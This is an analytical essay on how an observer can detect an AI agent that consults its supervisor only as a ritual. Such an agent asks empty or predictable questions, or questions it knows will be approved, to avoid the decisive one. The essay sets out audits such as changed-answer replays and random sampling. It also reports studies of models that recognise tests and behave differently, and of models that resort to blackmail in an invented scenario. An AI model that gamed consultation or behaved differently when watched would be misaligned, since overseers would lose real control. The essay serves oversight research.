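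The observer can partly correct for this by comparing the forecaster's average surprise with the average its forecasts imply. Suppose the agent asks only about natural features that it knows the supervisor doesn't mind losing. The forecaster doesn't know this and gives each "yes" a 70% chance. If those forecasts were right, about 30% of the answers would be "no" and the average surprise would be about 0.88 bits. If every answer is "yes", the average is only 0.51 bits, which suggests that the agent chose its questions using knowledge the forecaster lacked. For yes-or-no questions, it is easier to count the "no" answers.

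### Runs of approvals

Suppose an agent that picks questions without regard to the likely answer would be refused 10% of the time. Its chance of getting n approvals in a row is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.04 for 30 approvals and just under 0.01 for 44. An observer who finds 44 approvals and no refusals has good reason to doubt that the agent picked its questions that way.

The result depends heavily on the 10% figure, though, and the observer has to get that estimate from outside the log. If the supervisor would refuse 30% of the time, as with the wetland, it takes 13 approvals in a row to bring the probability of such a run below 0.01. If she would refuse 3% of the time, it takes 152. An observer with no outside estimate can only say which refusal rates the log makes implausible. After 30 straight approvals, these are rates above about 9.5%, which would give such a run less than a 5% chance.

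The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. Suppose the supervisor refuses everything on one project in ten and approves everything on the others. Her overall refusal rate is 10%, but a log of 30 questions from a single project has a 90% chance of containing only approvals.

### Other explanations for a run of approvals

A run of approvals that chance can't explain doesn't prove that the questions were empty. Suppose an agent builds 100 roads, each on a route with a wetland, and the supervisor minds losing 30 of the wetlands. For simplicity, assume the agent can predict her views perfectly.

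| What happens | Questions | Approved | Average worth to her per road |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks about every wetland and obeys | 100 | 70% | 8.2 |
| The agent foresees her refusals, goes round those 30 wetlands and asks about the other 70 | 70 | 100% | 8.2 |
| The agent asks about the safety code and drains every wetland | 100 | 100% | 1 |
| The agent asks about every wetland and would obey, but she approves without reading | 100 | 100% | 1 |

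The agent that foresees her refusals serves her as well as the one that asks about everything, but its approval rate is the same as in the two worst cases. People want an experienced assistant to learn what the boss will turn down and stop proposing it. An auditor who penalised unbroken runs of approvals would give such an agent a reason to propose a few plans it knows she will refuse, just to have some refusals on record.

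Many real refusals are easy to foresee. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the permissions they give to agents. In the survey, 62% said they would never grant access to sensitive data, 56% would never grant root access (control of the whole machine), and 23% would never allow deletion. An agent that had learned these limits would have no reason to ask for those permissions.

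Dropping requests that people are predicted to refuse can raise the approval rate. People allowed 69% of the requests in the data-sharing study. If an assistant made only the requests that the full model predicted they would allow, they would approve about 93%, even though nobody had changed their mind. The assistant would also drop 15% of the requests that people would have allowed, and those requests would not appear in a log of questions and answers.

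The agent's later actions can help distinguish these cases. In the second row of the table, the agent goes round 30 wetlands without asking. If the observer knows that draining them would have scored higher on the agent's own objective, the consultation was probably not a ritual, because the agent gave up those points voluntarily. But a log of actions doesn't usually include abandoned plans, and the road may have gone round a wetland because the ground was too soft.

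### What users of coding agents approve

The best figures on approval come from coding agents, many of which pause to ask the user to approve individual actions, such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading, but grants that most of the requests probably concern safe, routine commands.

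An observer can't tell from the approval rate which users were reading the commands. If 3% of the commands were unacceptable, users would approve 97% whether they refused exactly those or refused 3% at random without reading anything.

The expected refusal rate for one kind of question doesn't carry over to other kinds. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, but they reject single commands 3% of the time. The chance of 30 approvals in a row is less than one in a million at the first rate and 40% at the second. An observer who applied either rate to the other kind of question would reach a badly wrong conclusion.

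The figure also omits actions that users were never asked about. By June 2026, half the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed. The reported approval rate rose from 93% to 97%, even though such rules should lower it, since they mostly remove requests that users would have approved anyway. The agent may have been making better requests, users may have been paying less attention, or Anthropic may have changed how it counted.

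Finding out whether people were reading the prompts took an experiment. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also had a product to promote. It published the result when announcing an automatic check that replaces most prompts and that blocked 89% of the same commands.

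The result still matters for the run-of-approvals calculation. Suppose an attentive supervisor would refuse 10% of the agent's requests, but the real supervisor catches only 13.6% of those. She then refuses about 1.4% of all requests, and the chance of 30 approvals in a row is 66%. Such a run is hardly evidence that the agent chose its questions unfairly.

Users' own accounts suggest that inattention is common. Of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approvals. In the survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look,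 compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

The log's timestamps can help an observer judge whether the supervisor read a request. A "yes" two seconds after a long request suggests that she didn't, unless she had already gone through the plan.

### When the agent asked

A question comes too late to count as consultation if the agent has already committed itself. If it hires the diggers at 9:40, can't cancel them, and asks about the wetland at 10:15, the log is strong evidence that it wasn't consulting anyone.

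Asking first doesn't prove the opposite, because the agent may have settled on its plan before it wrote the question. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such early decisions in two small language models that write out their reasoning before they act. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical test applied to a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a tool such as a search engine. The probe scored above 0.9 before the model had written any reasoning, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

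The researchers then altered the models' internal activity to push them towards or away from using a tool. In one setting this reversed the decision in 79% of cases, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. For instance, a user asked a model to play the song "Baby Shark", but its only tool set the volume. Without the intervention, the model replied that it couldn't play music. When pushed towards using a tool, it wrote a justification for setting the volume to 100 and did so.

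In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a method that doesn't require looking inside the model. They cut off its reasoning after each sentence and made it answer at once. For one small model, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases, and when the task was to choose a tool it almost never changed. But *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model at four points in its reasoning and concluded that the decision formed late.

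None of these experiments involved consulting a person, and a model that leans towards a plan may still drop it when somebody says no. But the experiments do show that an observer may not be able to tell when an agent decided from the order of entries in a log, or even from the agent's written reasoning.

A late question can also be good. The foreman at the tunnel hears "May I start?" when the plan is complete and the pumps are ready, and his "no" still saves the repair crew. So the observer should compare the time of the question with the last moment when a refusal could have changed the outcome. Question A, about the safety code, does well on this measure because the agent can ask it before anyone has drawn a map, but it is still useless.

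### What the question was about

The most direct measure is whether the question concerned the choice that determined the outcome. This rules out the questions about the safety code and the signs, because neither affects the route. But it also requires the most knowledge, because the observer has to know what options the agent had and which of them mattered to the supervisor. The log may not record either. Asking whether the road should meet the safety code looks diligent to an observer who has never heard of the wetland.

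Relevance is even harder to judge when the agent asks about only part of the right subject. The agent that had to ask about one of ten natural features picked one that it knew the supervisor wouldn't mind losing, then cleared all ten. Its log would be the same if she didn't mind losing any of them, because her opinion of the other nine isn't recorded. An observer can see that the agent cleared nine features without asking, but not whether this harmed her.

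Relevance also depends on whether the agent asks about single steps or about the whole approach. When Wu and colleagues asked the 203 developers why they step in while a coding agent is working, 65% said that it misunderstands the task, 54% that it takes a wrong or overcomplicated approach and 51% that it changes more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned risky commands. A log of permission prompts may contain many sensible questions about commands and none about the approach, even though the developer was more likely to object to the approach.

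The observer could use another model to rate how relevant the questions are, but the customer-service experiments showed that a model may rate questions highly even when they don't help.

### How courts judge a consultation

English courts have the same problem when a public body has a duty to consult people and somebody claims that it only went through the motions. In *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), a judge overturned a council's decision to close two schools because it had not consulted the parents properly. He accepted four requirements that the barrister Stephen Sedley had proposed, now known as the Gunning criteria:

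1. The body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give sufficient reasons for a proposal to allow people to consider it intelligently and respond.
3. It must give them adequate time to do so.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides.

Lower courts relied on these criteria for decades before the UK Supreme Court approved them in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014) noted with surprise that the country's highest court had never done so before.

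The case arose when the British government abolished a national benefit that helped poorer households pay council tax, a local property tax. Each council in England had to design its own replacement with about 10% less funding and consult residents on a draft. Haringey, in north London, proposed cutting working-age claimants' support by about a fifth. It delivered a letter, an explanatory booklet and a questionnaire to 36,000 households and gave them nearly twelve weeks to reply.

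Haringey's letter told residents that the loss of funding meant that their support would change. The questionnaire asked whether the reduction should fall equally on all working-age claimants and whether some groups should be protected at the expense of the others. Neither document mentioned that the council could instead raise council tax, cut services or draw on its reserves, which stood at £76.8 million. Yet 58% of English councils had found other ways to absorb some or all of the shortfall.

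Haringey's consultation would have done well on most of the measures an observer could take from a log. The answers were hard to predict and showed no suspicious run of approvals, since 43% of the 1,251 completed questionnaires agreed with spreading the cut equally and 44% disagreed. Haringey asked before the council voted, and after reading the responses it exempted disabled people from the cut. All five judges still ruled the consultation unlawful. Lord Reed wrote that there had been "no consultation on the fundamental basis of the scheme". Haringey had let residents influence how it shared out the cut among claimants, but had presented the cut itself as inevitable.

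The lower courts had sided with Haringey, reasoning that residents could easily have thought of the alternatives themselves. Lord Wilson pointed out that very few had done so. The responses included at least ten suggestions to cut services and at least eleven to raise council tax. He added that Haringey's reasons for rejecting the alternatives weren't obvious even if the alternatives were, and that he still couldn't work out those reasons after reading its evidence. He thought a brief mention would have been enough, and cited Birmingham's consultation as a fair one. Birmingham also preferred to cut support, but it told residents that keeping support at the old level would mean raising council tax by about 4.4%, cutting services, or both.

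The court declared the consultation unlawful but didn't order a new one. The law already required Haringey to consult again if it revised its scheme. Otherwise, Lord Wilson thought it disproportionate to order a new consultation on a scheme that would by then have been running for two years. The remedy would be even more limited if a flawed consultation were detected only after a wetland had been drained.

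### Applying the criteria to an agent's log

The requirement of sufficient reasons carries over best, because the log contains the wording of each question. An observer can check whether the agent told the supervisor about the wetland, the longer route and its reasons for preferring the shorter one. Question A fails this test in the same way as Haringey's letter, by taking the main choice for granted. Permission prompts can fail it too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports, 31 of which involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script authorises whatever the script contains.

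To apply this test, the observer needs to know which alternatives the agent left out. The judges had an internal report, written before the consultation, in which Haringey considered and rejected absorbing the shortfall. An ordinary log doesn't show such alternatives unless the agent has to record the options it considered.

An observer can easily measure whether someone had adequate time for a single question, but has to allow for all the other questions the person was answering. Haringey's residents had nearly twelve weeks for one questionnaire, while a coding agent's user may face hundreds of prompts in a day. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

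The formative-stage criterion carries over only in part, because an observer can see from a log that the agent had already acted, but not that it had already decided. Courts can't observe a public body's intentions directly either, and they allow it to consult on the option it prefers. An agent that favours draining the wetland can therefore still consult properly if it has taken no irreversible step and would change its plan if the answer were "no".

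The hardest criterion to apply is conscientious consideration, which concerns whether the agent would change its plan. Haringey received objections, so the judges could compare them with what it did next. A log that contains only approvals doesn't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. A few refusals followed by changed plans would be better evidence. However, requiring a quota of refusals would be an example of the "mechanistic approach" to consultation that Lord Reed warned against, since an agent could meet the quota by proposing plans it never wanted. Putting a random sample of the agent's decisions to the supervisor would give the agent less room to do that, and could distinguish an agent that foresees her refusals from one that avoids them.

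## Tests that change the answers or pick the questions at random

An observer who wants to put a random sample of decisions to the supervisor needs more access than a log provides. That access may also let the observer rerun the agent with a different answer, or work out which questions it should have asked. The methods come from causal inference, auditing and statistics, and the studies that follow applied them to problems other than ritual consultation.

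### Changing the answer

The observer restores the agent to the moment before it received the supervisor's answer, substitutes a different answer, and lets the agent continue in a simulation. Suppose the agent asked question B ("May I drain the wetland?") and the answer was "yes". If the observer changes this to "no", an agent that must obey goes around the wetland, while one that may ignore the answer and has the faulty objective drains it anyway. If the agent asked question A (about the safety code), a "no" might lead it to build a road that breaks the code, but it would still drain the wetland. The observer therefore has to decide in advance which parts of the outcome matter to the supervisor. If changing the answers never affects those parts, the consultation was probably a ritual.

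Unlike a measure of surprise, this test gives the right result for the night foreman at the tunnel, because the pumps stay off if the observer changes his usual "yes" to "no".

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) used a similar replay on agents that search for documents. It removed one document from a list of search results and reran the agent from that step, keeping the record of everything before it. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also restored the state of the agent's tools and used the same fixed version of the model to finish both runs. Without these precautions, the two runs could differ for reasons unrelated to the change.

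Runs can also differ by chance, because language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose an agent drains the wetland in 60% of runs, whatever it hears about the colour of the signs, and the log shows a run in which it did. The observer changes "green" to "blue", reruns the agent 100 times, and finds that it drains the wetland in 60 of them. Compared with the log, the change seems to have prevented the draining 40 times. But reruns with "green" would have given about the same result, so the observer should compare the "blue" reruns with "green" reruns instead of the log. Mahale (2026) proves in a draft paper, *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, that comparing reruns with the log can give a step with no influence exactly the same score as the decisive step.

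Mahale's alternative is to reuse the random draws from the original run, so that a step with no influence has an effect of exactly zero. However, an effect of zero doesn't prove that a step has no influence. In Mahale's example, an agent looks something up, and a later step copies the result nine times out of ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the look-up result and the later step's result. When the later step reverses the look-up result, changing the look-up moves the two by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the outcome stays the same. One rerun is therefore not enough to show that a step has no influence. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) reran models 100 times from each sentence of reasoning they tested in *Thought Branches*.

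An irrelevant change of wording can affect what an agent does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) added a sentence to a model's unfinished reasoning and then made it choose an action. A neutral sentence that named no action still changed the model's preferred action in 9.6% of cases. So the observer also needs to rerun the agent with the original answer reworded. If the agent drains the wetland in 97 of 100 runs after the original "yes", 92 after a reworded "yes" and 6 after a "no", the answer clearly matters, but it wouldn't if the last figure were 93.

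The new answer also has to be believable. Macar and colleagues studied models that resort to blackmail in an invented scenario, and inserted sentences into their reasoning to discourage it. Handwritten sentences had little effect, but sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much more, and sometimes eliminated the blackmail. The problem may be smaller for a supervisor's reply, which comes from outside the agent's reasoning, but it would still help if the observer copied the wording of the supervisor's past refusals. A believable "no" to question A is hard to write, because few supervisors would say that a road shouldn't meet the safety code. An agent that ignores such an answer may have taken it for a mistake.

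### Predicting which answers an agent will respond to

An observer who knows how the agent works can predict some of these results. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, which show an agent's decision, its utility and the relevant facts, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from a fact to the decision means the agent observes that fact before it decides.

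A policy responds to a fact X if

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some value x and some ε

Here ε stands for all the random factors, D(ε) is the agent's ordinary decision, and D_x(ε) is its decision if somebody sets X to x without changing the random factors. This is the changed-answer test with the original random draws. X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. X has value of information if observing it before deciding would raise the agent's expected score.

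To find possible response incentives, one first deletes the arrow into the decision from every observation that is useless to the agent. An observation is useless if, given the decision and the other observations, it gives no further information about the utility that the decision can affect. A response incentive on X is possible only if a path of arrows still leads from X to the decision. To check for value of information, one adds an arrow from X to the decision and checks whether the same deletion would remove it.

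An accurate predictor may have to respond to a fact even when learning that fact directly would not help it, and the reverse is also possible. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education and therefore grades, and gender has no effect on grades. An accurate predictor has to respond to the school, and through it to race, but learning a student's race would not help a predictor that already knew the school. If the university hides the school, the predictor can no longer respond to race, although learning a student's race would now help it.

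In the road example, the supervisor's opinion of the wetland determines her answer to B, which the agent hears before it picks a route. If the agent shares her values, her opinion also affects its utility, so it has a reason to respond to her answer. Under the faulty objective, utility depends only on the route. Once the route is known, her answer provides no further information about utility, so the arrow from her answer to the decision disappears. In the changed-answer test, changing her answer should then have no effect on the route.

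A heavy penalty for disobedience can represent a binding answer, and it adds an arrow from her answer to the agent's utility. The agent then responds to B. Hearing the answer is now worth 4.2 to the agent, because without it the agent would go round to be safe and get 4 instead of averaging 8.2. Yet the agent still loses 1.8 by asking B instead of A, because if it never asks B, it can't be penalised for disobeying a "no". Everitt and colleagues analyse a single decision, but here the agent makes two, choosing a question and then a route. A diagram of the route decision can show that the agent will obey an answer about the wetland, but it can't show that the agent will ask for one.

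The diagrams also can't show how strong an incentive is, and the observer must know what causes what to use them. Everitt and colleagues note that these causal relationships often follow from the designers' own choices. A system's values are harder to know when its goals came from training, but the changed-answer test works without that knowledge.

### When the agent recognises the simulation

An agent that recognises a simulation may behave better in it than in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had a language model judge whether recorded runs came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The researchers then took real conversations, removed the last reply and had a model write a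 new one. On three measures of how test-like these runs seemed, the results were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use. A changed-answer test can also start from a real log, with only the supervisor's answer replaced by a false one.

After the answer, the agent goes on to use its tools, and their responses are harder to fake. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate tool responses for coding agents. A judge that saw a real run and a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original run, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. A construction site would probably be harder to simulate than a codebase.

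Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the agent does. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since some kinds of episode may both arouse suspicion and make safe behaviour easier. In one episode, the model wrote that it was in a simulated test where refusing might be correct, but then carried out the instruction.

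An agent may recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. So an agent that obeys every "no" in a simulation may still ignore a real one. If it ignores a "no" in a simulation, the evidence against it is stronger, because suspecting a test would normally give it a reason to obey.

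An observer can also avoid simulation by randomising during real use. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, propose tossing a coin each time an agent reaches a certain kind of decision, to decide whether someone reviews the proposed action before the agent takes it. This needs no access to the agent's internals. In their experiments, review improved the handling of several kinds of customer order. In another set of tasks, the effect of review varied with the agent and the skill involved.

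For the road, a coin flip could determine whether the agent has to consult its supervisor. If the agent consults A, she does no better on average than when it doesn't. If it consults B and obeys, the consultation makes a clear difference. But skipping consultations at random leaves some real wetlands unprotected, so this method suits reversible decisions.

Changing the answers can't reveal that the agent picked a safe question. In the earlier example, the agent had to ask a binding question about one of ten natural features, and it chose one it knew the supervisor didn't mind losing. If the observer changes the supervisor's "yes" to "no", the agent spares that feature and passes the test, but it still clears the others, including those she would have wanted to keep.

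### Drawing decisions at random

The observer can find out what the agent left out of its questions by drawing decisions at random from everything the agent plans to do and asking the supervisor whether she approves of each. The best time to draw them is after the agent has settled its plans but before it acts, because the agent can't prepare for the chosen cases and the supervisor can still stop a bad plan.

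In an invented case, the supervisor refuses 1 of the agent's own 200 questions and 12 of 200 randomly drawn decisions. The refusal rates are 0.5% and 6%, a difference of 5.5 percentage points. If the true rates were equal, the best estimate of both would be 13/400, or 3.25%, and the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.0325 × 0.9675 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.0177

or 1.77 points. The observed difference is about 3.1 times as large. The formula is only approximate when one of the counts is 1, but an exact calculation agrees with it. If the rates were equal, chance would split 13 refusals this unevenly about 3 times in 1,000.

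The sample separates agents that a log of questions can't tell apart:

| What the agent does with plans she would refuse | Refusals among its own 200 questions | Refusals among 200 sampled decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps them and doesn't ask about them | 1 | 12 |
| Asks about them and obeys | 40 | 1 |

The observer draws from the list of things the agent is about to do, so the agent can take a plan off the list by dropping it, but not by keeping it and avoiding the subject.

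Lawyers use the same method to check for missing evidence. *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018) was a dispute over the price of a drug, heard in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. After a company had searched its files by keyword and handed over the relevant documents, the plaintiffs wanted it to check a random sample of the documents the search had not returned. They asked for 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error, which by the usual formula takes about 2,400 documents. The company objected to the expense but offered no evidence of it, and the court found the sample reasonable and proportionate.

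A larger log of the agent's own questions would not replace these tests, because the agent chose the questions. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, illustrate it with predictions of reoffending based on records of pre-trial release. If a judge kept a defendant in custody, nobody can observe how he would have behaved on release. They argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the person choosing the cases may know things that the records don't show. Likewise, an agent that knows its supervisor well may choose its questions using knowledge that the log doesn't show.

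The observer can draw decisions with different probabilities, but must know those probabilities and correct for them. If the observer draws half of the irreversible decisions and 2% of the rest, a refusal in the first group counts as 2 and one in the second as 50. Meng and colleagues use this kind of weighting when they replay only some of an agent's steps. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) shows why the correction matters, using an example in which cases have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. If an auditor checks every case that scores above 0.5 and 10% of the others, the plain average of the checked cases is about 0.70, but the true average is 0.5.

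Sampling requires a complete list of the agent's decisions, divided into sensible units. If the only entry is "build the road", the supervisor may approve it without learning that the road would destroy a wetland. Suppose instead that the agent builds 100 roads and splits each into 1,000 entries, mostly about bolts and signs, and that 30 of the 100,000 entries concern wetlands she minds losing. A sample of 200 would then include, on average, 0.06 of those 30 entries.

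The supervisor also has to judge the sampled cases carefully. If she caught unacceptable plans only as often as the testers in the permission-prompt experiment refused the dangerous command, the 12 refusals would fall to one or two and the difference would disappear. The agent's own questions may make her less careful. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that people who had answered an assistant's clarifying questions engaged less with its response and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it was wrong.

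She may also judge the sampled cases differently because she knows where they came from. ACEDS, a trade association for specialists in electronic evidence, lists a similar bias among people who check a sample knowing that somebody has already judged every document in it irrelevant. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on checking labels assigned by AI, recommends hiding the outcome under study from the person who checks the labels. The observer could reword the agent's own questions neutrally, mix them with the sampled decisions and hide which are which. The rewording would also remove any flattering language that had helped the agent get a "yes".

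Small samples are often inconclusive. At the same refusal rates, two sets of 50 would produce about 0 and 3 refusals, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Even a sample large enough to expose the pattern prevents little harm. If the agent makes 10,000 decisions and the supervisor would refuse 6% of them, a sample of 200 stops about 12 of the 600 bad decisions. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) includes a purely random auditing rule that keeps the error rate within a set limit, however often the AI is wrong. Keeping the error rate within 5% this way requires auditing 95% of the decisions.

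### Finding the question the agent didn't ask

Counting refusals treats them all alike, so 12 objections to the colour of road signs count as much as 12 lost wetlands. To take the stakes into account, the observer can list the questions the agent could have asked, estimate the value of information of each by the supervisor's values, and calculate

gap = VoI of the best available question − VoI of the question asked

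In the road example, B is worth 4.2 and A is worth 0, so the gap is 4.2. A large gap means the agent passed over a question that would have helped her much more. Large gaps across many decisions are evidence of ritual consultation.

Her loss averages 8.2 − 1 = 7.2, but the gap measures only the quality of the question. Of the loss, 4.2 came from not having the answer, and the other 3 came from draining the wetland when going round it was the better choice without an answer.

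REVOIR, the question-asking method from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, already does most of this calculation. An observer could run it on the agent's log, using the supervisor's values instead of the agent's objective.

The result is only as reliable as the observer's model of those values. The table shows how the gap changes if the observer misjudges only the value she places on draining the wetland when she minds losing it.

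| Observer's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|
| −20 (correct) | 4.2 |
| −10 | 4.2 |
| −5 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 1.2 |
| +4 | 0 |

An observer who badly underestimates her attachment to the wetland would find nothing wrong with question A. The result also depends on how likely the observer thinks she is to say yes. If the agent had good evidence that she was 99% likely to say yes, question B was worth only 0.24 when the agent chose what to ask, and it would be unfair to use a gap of 4.2 to blame the agent for not asking B.

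A long list of questions can produce a gap by chance. Suppose the observer lists 100 worthless questions and estimates the value of each with a typical error of 0.5, as likely to be too high as too low. The highest estimate will average about 1.25, purely because it has the largest upward error of the 100. The observer can correct for this by re-estimating that question's value from new simulations.

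A short list may leave out the question that matters. An observer who has never heard of the wetland won't think of B and will report a gap of zero. Random sampling can help because it doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the right question. If the supervisor refuses a sampled plan because it would destroy a wetland, the observer can add wetlands to the list and recalculate the gap for every road the agent has built.

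## How the consultation rule could be rewritten

An audit can expose ritual consultation, but the agent will keep asking about the safety code as long as any question earns the bonus. The designer can base the bonus on something that distinguishes useful questions from empty ones, or let somebody else choose the questions. The table shows what each question in the road example would earn under four bonus rules. The last column is the expected score, in bits, for an honest forecast of the answer.

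| Question | Fixed bonus | Answer entropy | VoI for the supervisor | Forecast score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safety code | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |
| B: wetland | 1 | 0.88 | 4.2 | −0.88 |
| C: colour of the signs | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Question B gets the highest reward only if the designer rewards the value of information. If answers are binding, its reward must also be at least 1.8 higher than the other questions' rewards, because asking B lowers the agent's own score by an average of 1.8.

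### Paying for unpredictable answers

Suppose the designer rewards the agent for each bit of information in the supervisor's answer. Question A then earns almost nothing, because its answer is predictable. Question C, about the signs, earns more than B and doesn't put the short route at risk, so the agent asks C however high the reward per bit. If the designer bans questions about signs, the agent can ask any other question the supervisor is equally likely to answer either way, and the supervisor still loses the wetland.

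Burda, Edwards and colleagues ran into this problem in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), where they rewarded agents for seeing things they had failed to predict. The agents learned to play many video games without receiving the game's score. But if events are truly random, even an agent with a perfect model of its surroundings keeps earning this reward, and the expected amount is the entropy of what happens next. To show this, the researchers put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent took far longer to learn the way to the goal, although it sometimes got there reliably in the end.

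This "noisy TV" problem has persisted despite several attempts to fix it. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent rewarded for novelty spent two to four times as long in the room with the television as an agent trained by a goal-directed method, even after it had found the goal. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), Hou, An and Du reward an agent for improving its predictions rather than for surprise, since an agent can't get better at predicting static. In one test, the agent could take an action that replaced its observations with random numbers. This noise cut the range of states it explored by 12%, compared with 33% to 86% for six older methods.

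Paying for learning would not rule out C, though. The supervisor really does have a favourite colour, and the agent really does learn it.

Robots that learn people's preferences by asking have had a similar fault. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) examined a popular method that picks the question expected to eliminate the most hypotheses about what the person wants. They proved that a question with identical options, such as "Green signs or green signs?", gets the highest possible score, because the robot can't predict which option the person will pick. The method had worked in practice only because the search usually stopped at some other question. When they used information gain instead, such a question got the lowest possible score.

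Information gain still allows C. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that a robot can waste questions on details of a person's preferences that make no difference to what it should do. Their method chooses questions that help the robot work out how to behave, and it beat information gain in their experiments. To apply it to the road, somebody would have to specify that "behave" means choosing the route and not the signs, and after that, calculating the value of information would take little more work.

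### Paying for valuable answers

If the designer adds v to the agent's score for each point of VoI, the agent scores 8.2 + 4.2v by asking B and 10 by asking A or C, so it asks B, the question about the wetland, once v exceeds about 0.43. The answer must also be binding. VoI measures what an answer would be worth to someone who made the best use of it, so the agent could otherwise earn the bonus and ignore a "no".

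The figure of 4.2 comes from the supervisor's values, so the payment works only if someone other than the road-building agent calculates it. If the agent reports the value, it can claim that her opinion of the safety code is worth 50. Her answer won't expose the lie, because it reveals her opinion but not how much knowing it was worth. The method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues lets the agent value its own questions. That suits an assistant that already tries to serve the user, but here it would let the faulty agent set the value that determines its own payment.

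An outside calculation needs some independent standard. Li and colleagues use the correct answer to the user's request, which is available only in training. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, found a substitute for that answer when the agent's task is repairing software. They removed different kinds of information from 700 bug reports and estimated how much each kind contributed to a successful repair. They then trained a small model to ask about the kinds that mattered most, with a weight of 0.34 for error messages and 0.065 for outside documents. With this model asking 3.0 questions per bug, a coding agent fixed 36.8% of the bugs. It fixed 35.6% with the much larger GPT-5 asking 5.1 questions per bug, and 22.4% with no questions. When the small model was trained without the weights, the agent fixed 32.0%.

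Besides applying the weights, the training rejected a set of questions if too many of them asked for facts already in the report. Vijayvargiya and colleagues explain that without this filter, a model that has read "the build failed with exit code 1" will ask what exit code the build returned. Such a question does well on the later tests because the user can easily answer it. Most of the model's early attempts failed this filter, so a model with no plan to protect was asking questions very like question A.

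A designer could weight topics for road-building in the same way, giving natural features a high weight and signs a low one. This would rule out A and C. But the agent that must ask about one of ten natural features could still pick one the supervisor doesn't mind losing, because all ten belong to the same category.

Rewarding answers that change what the agent does might seem simpler. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in training. After each reply, it compares the probability of the agent's next action with what that probability would have been if the reply had read "No information found." This doesn't require knowing the right answer. The paper proves that the expected reward equals the information the reply carries about the agent's next action.

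For an agent that does exactly what the supervisor tells it, the information reward is the entropy of her answer. Question B then earns 0.88 bits and question C earns 1, because "green" changes which signs the agent orders. If the agent ignores her opinion of the wetland, B earns nothing. Kong and colleagues avoid this by also rewarding success at the user's task. Their method worked well when the information reward had a weight of 0.1 to 0.5, but performance dropped sharply at 2.0, where the agent had too much incentive to seek replies. The road-building agent's task score is itself faulty, so rewarding success at that task would not correct its choice of question.

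### Scoring the agent's forecasts

The designer could also make the agent state its forecast before each question, so that anyone can see which answers it expected. It then needs a reason to be honest. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If the forecaster believes the probabilities are q but reports p, its expected score is

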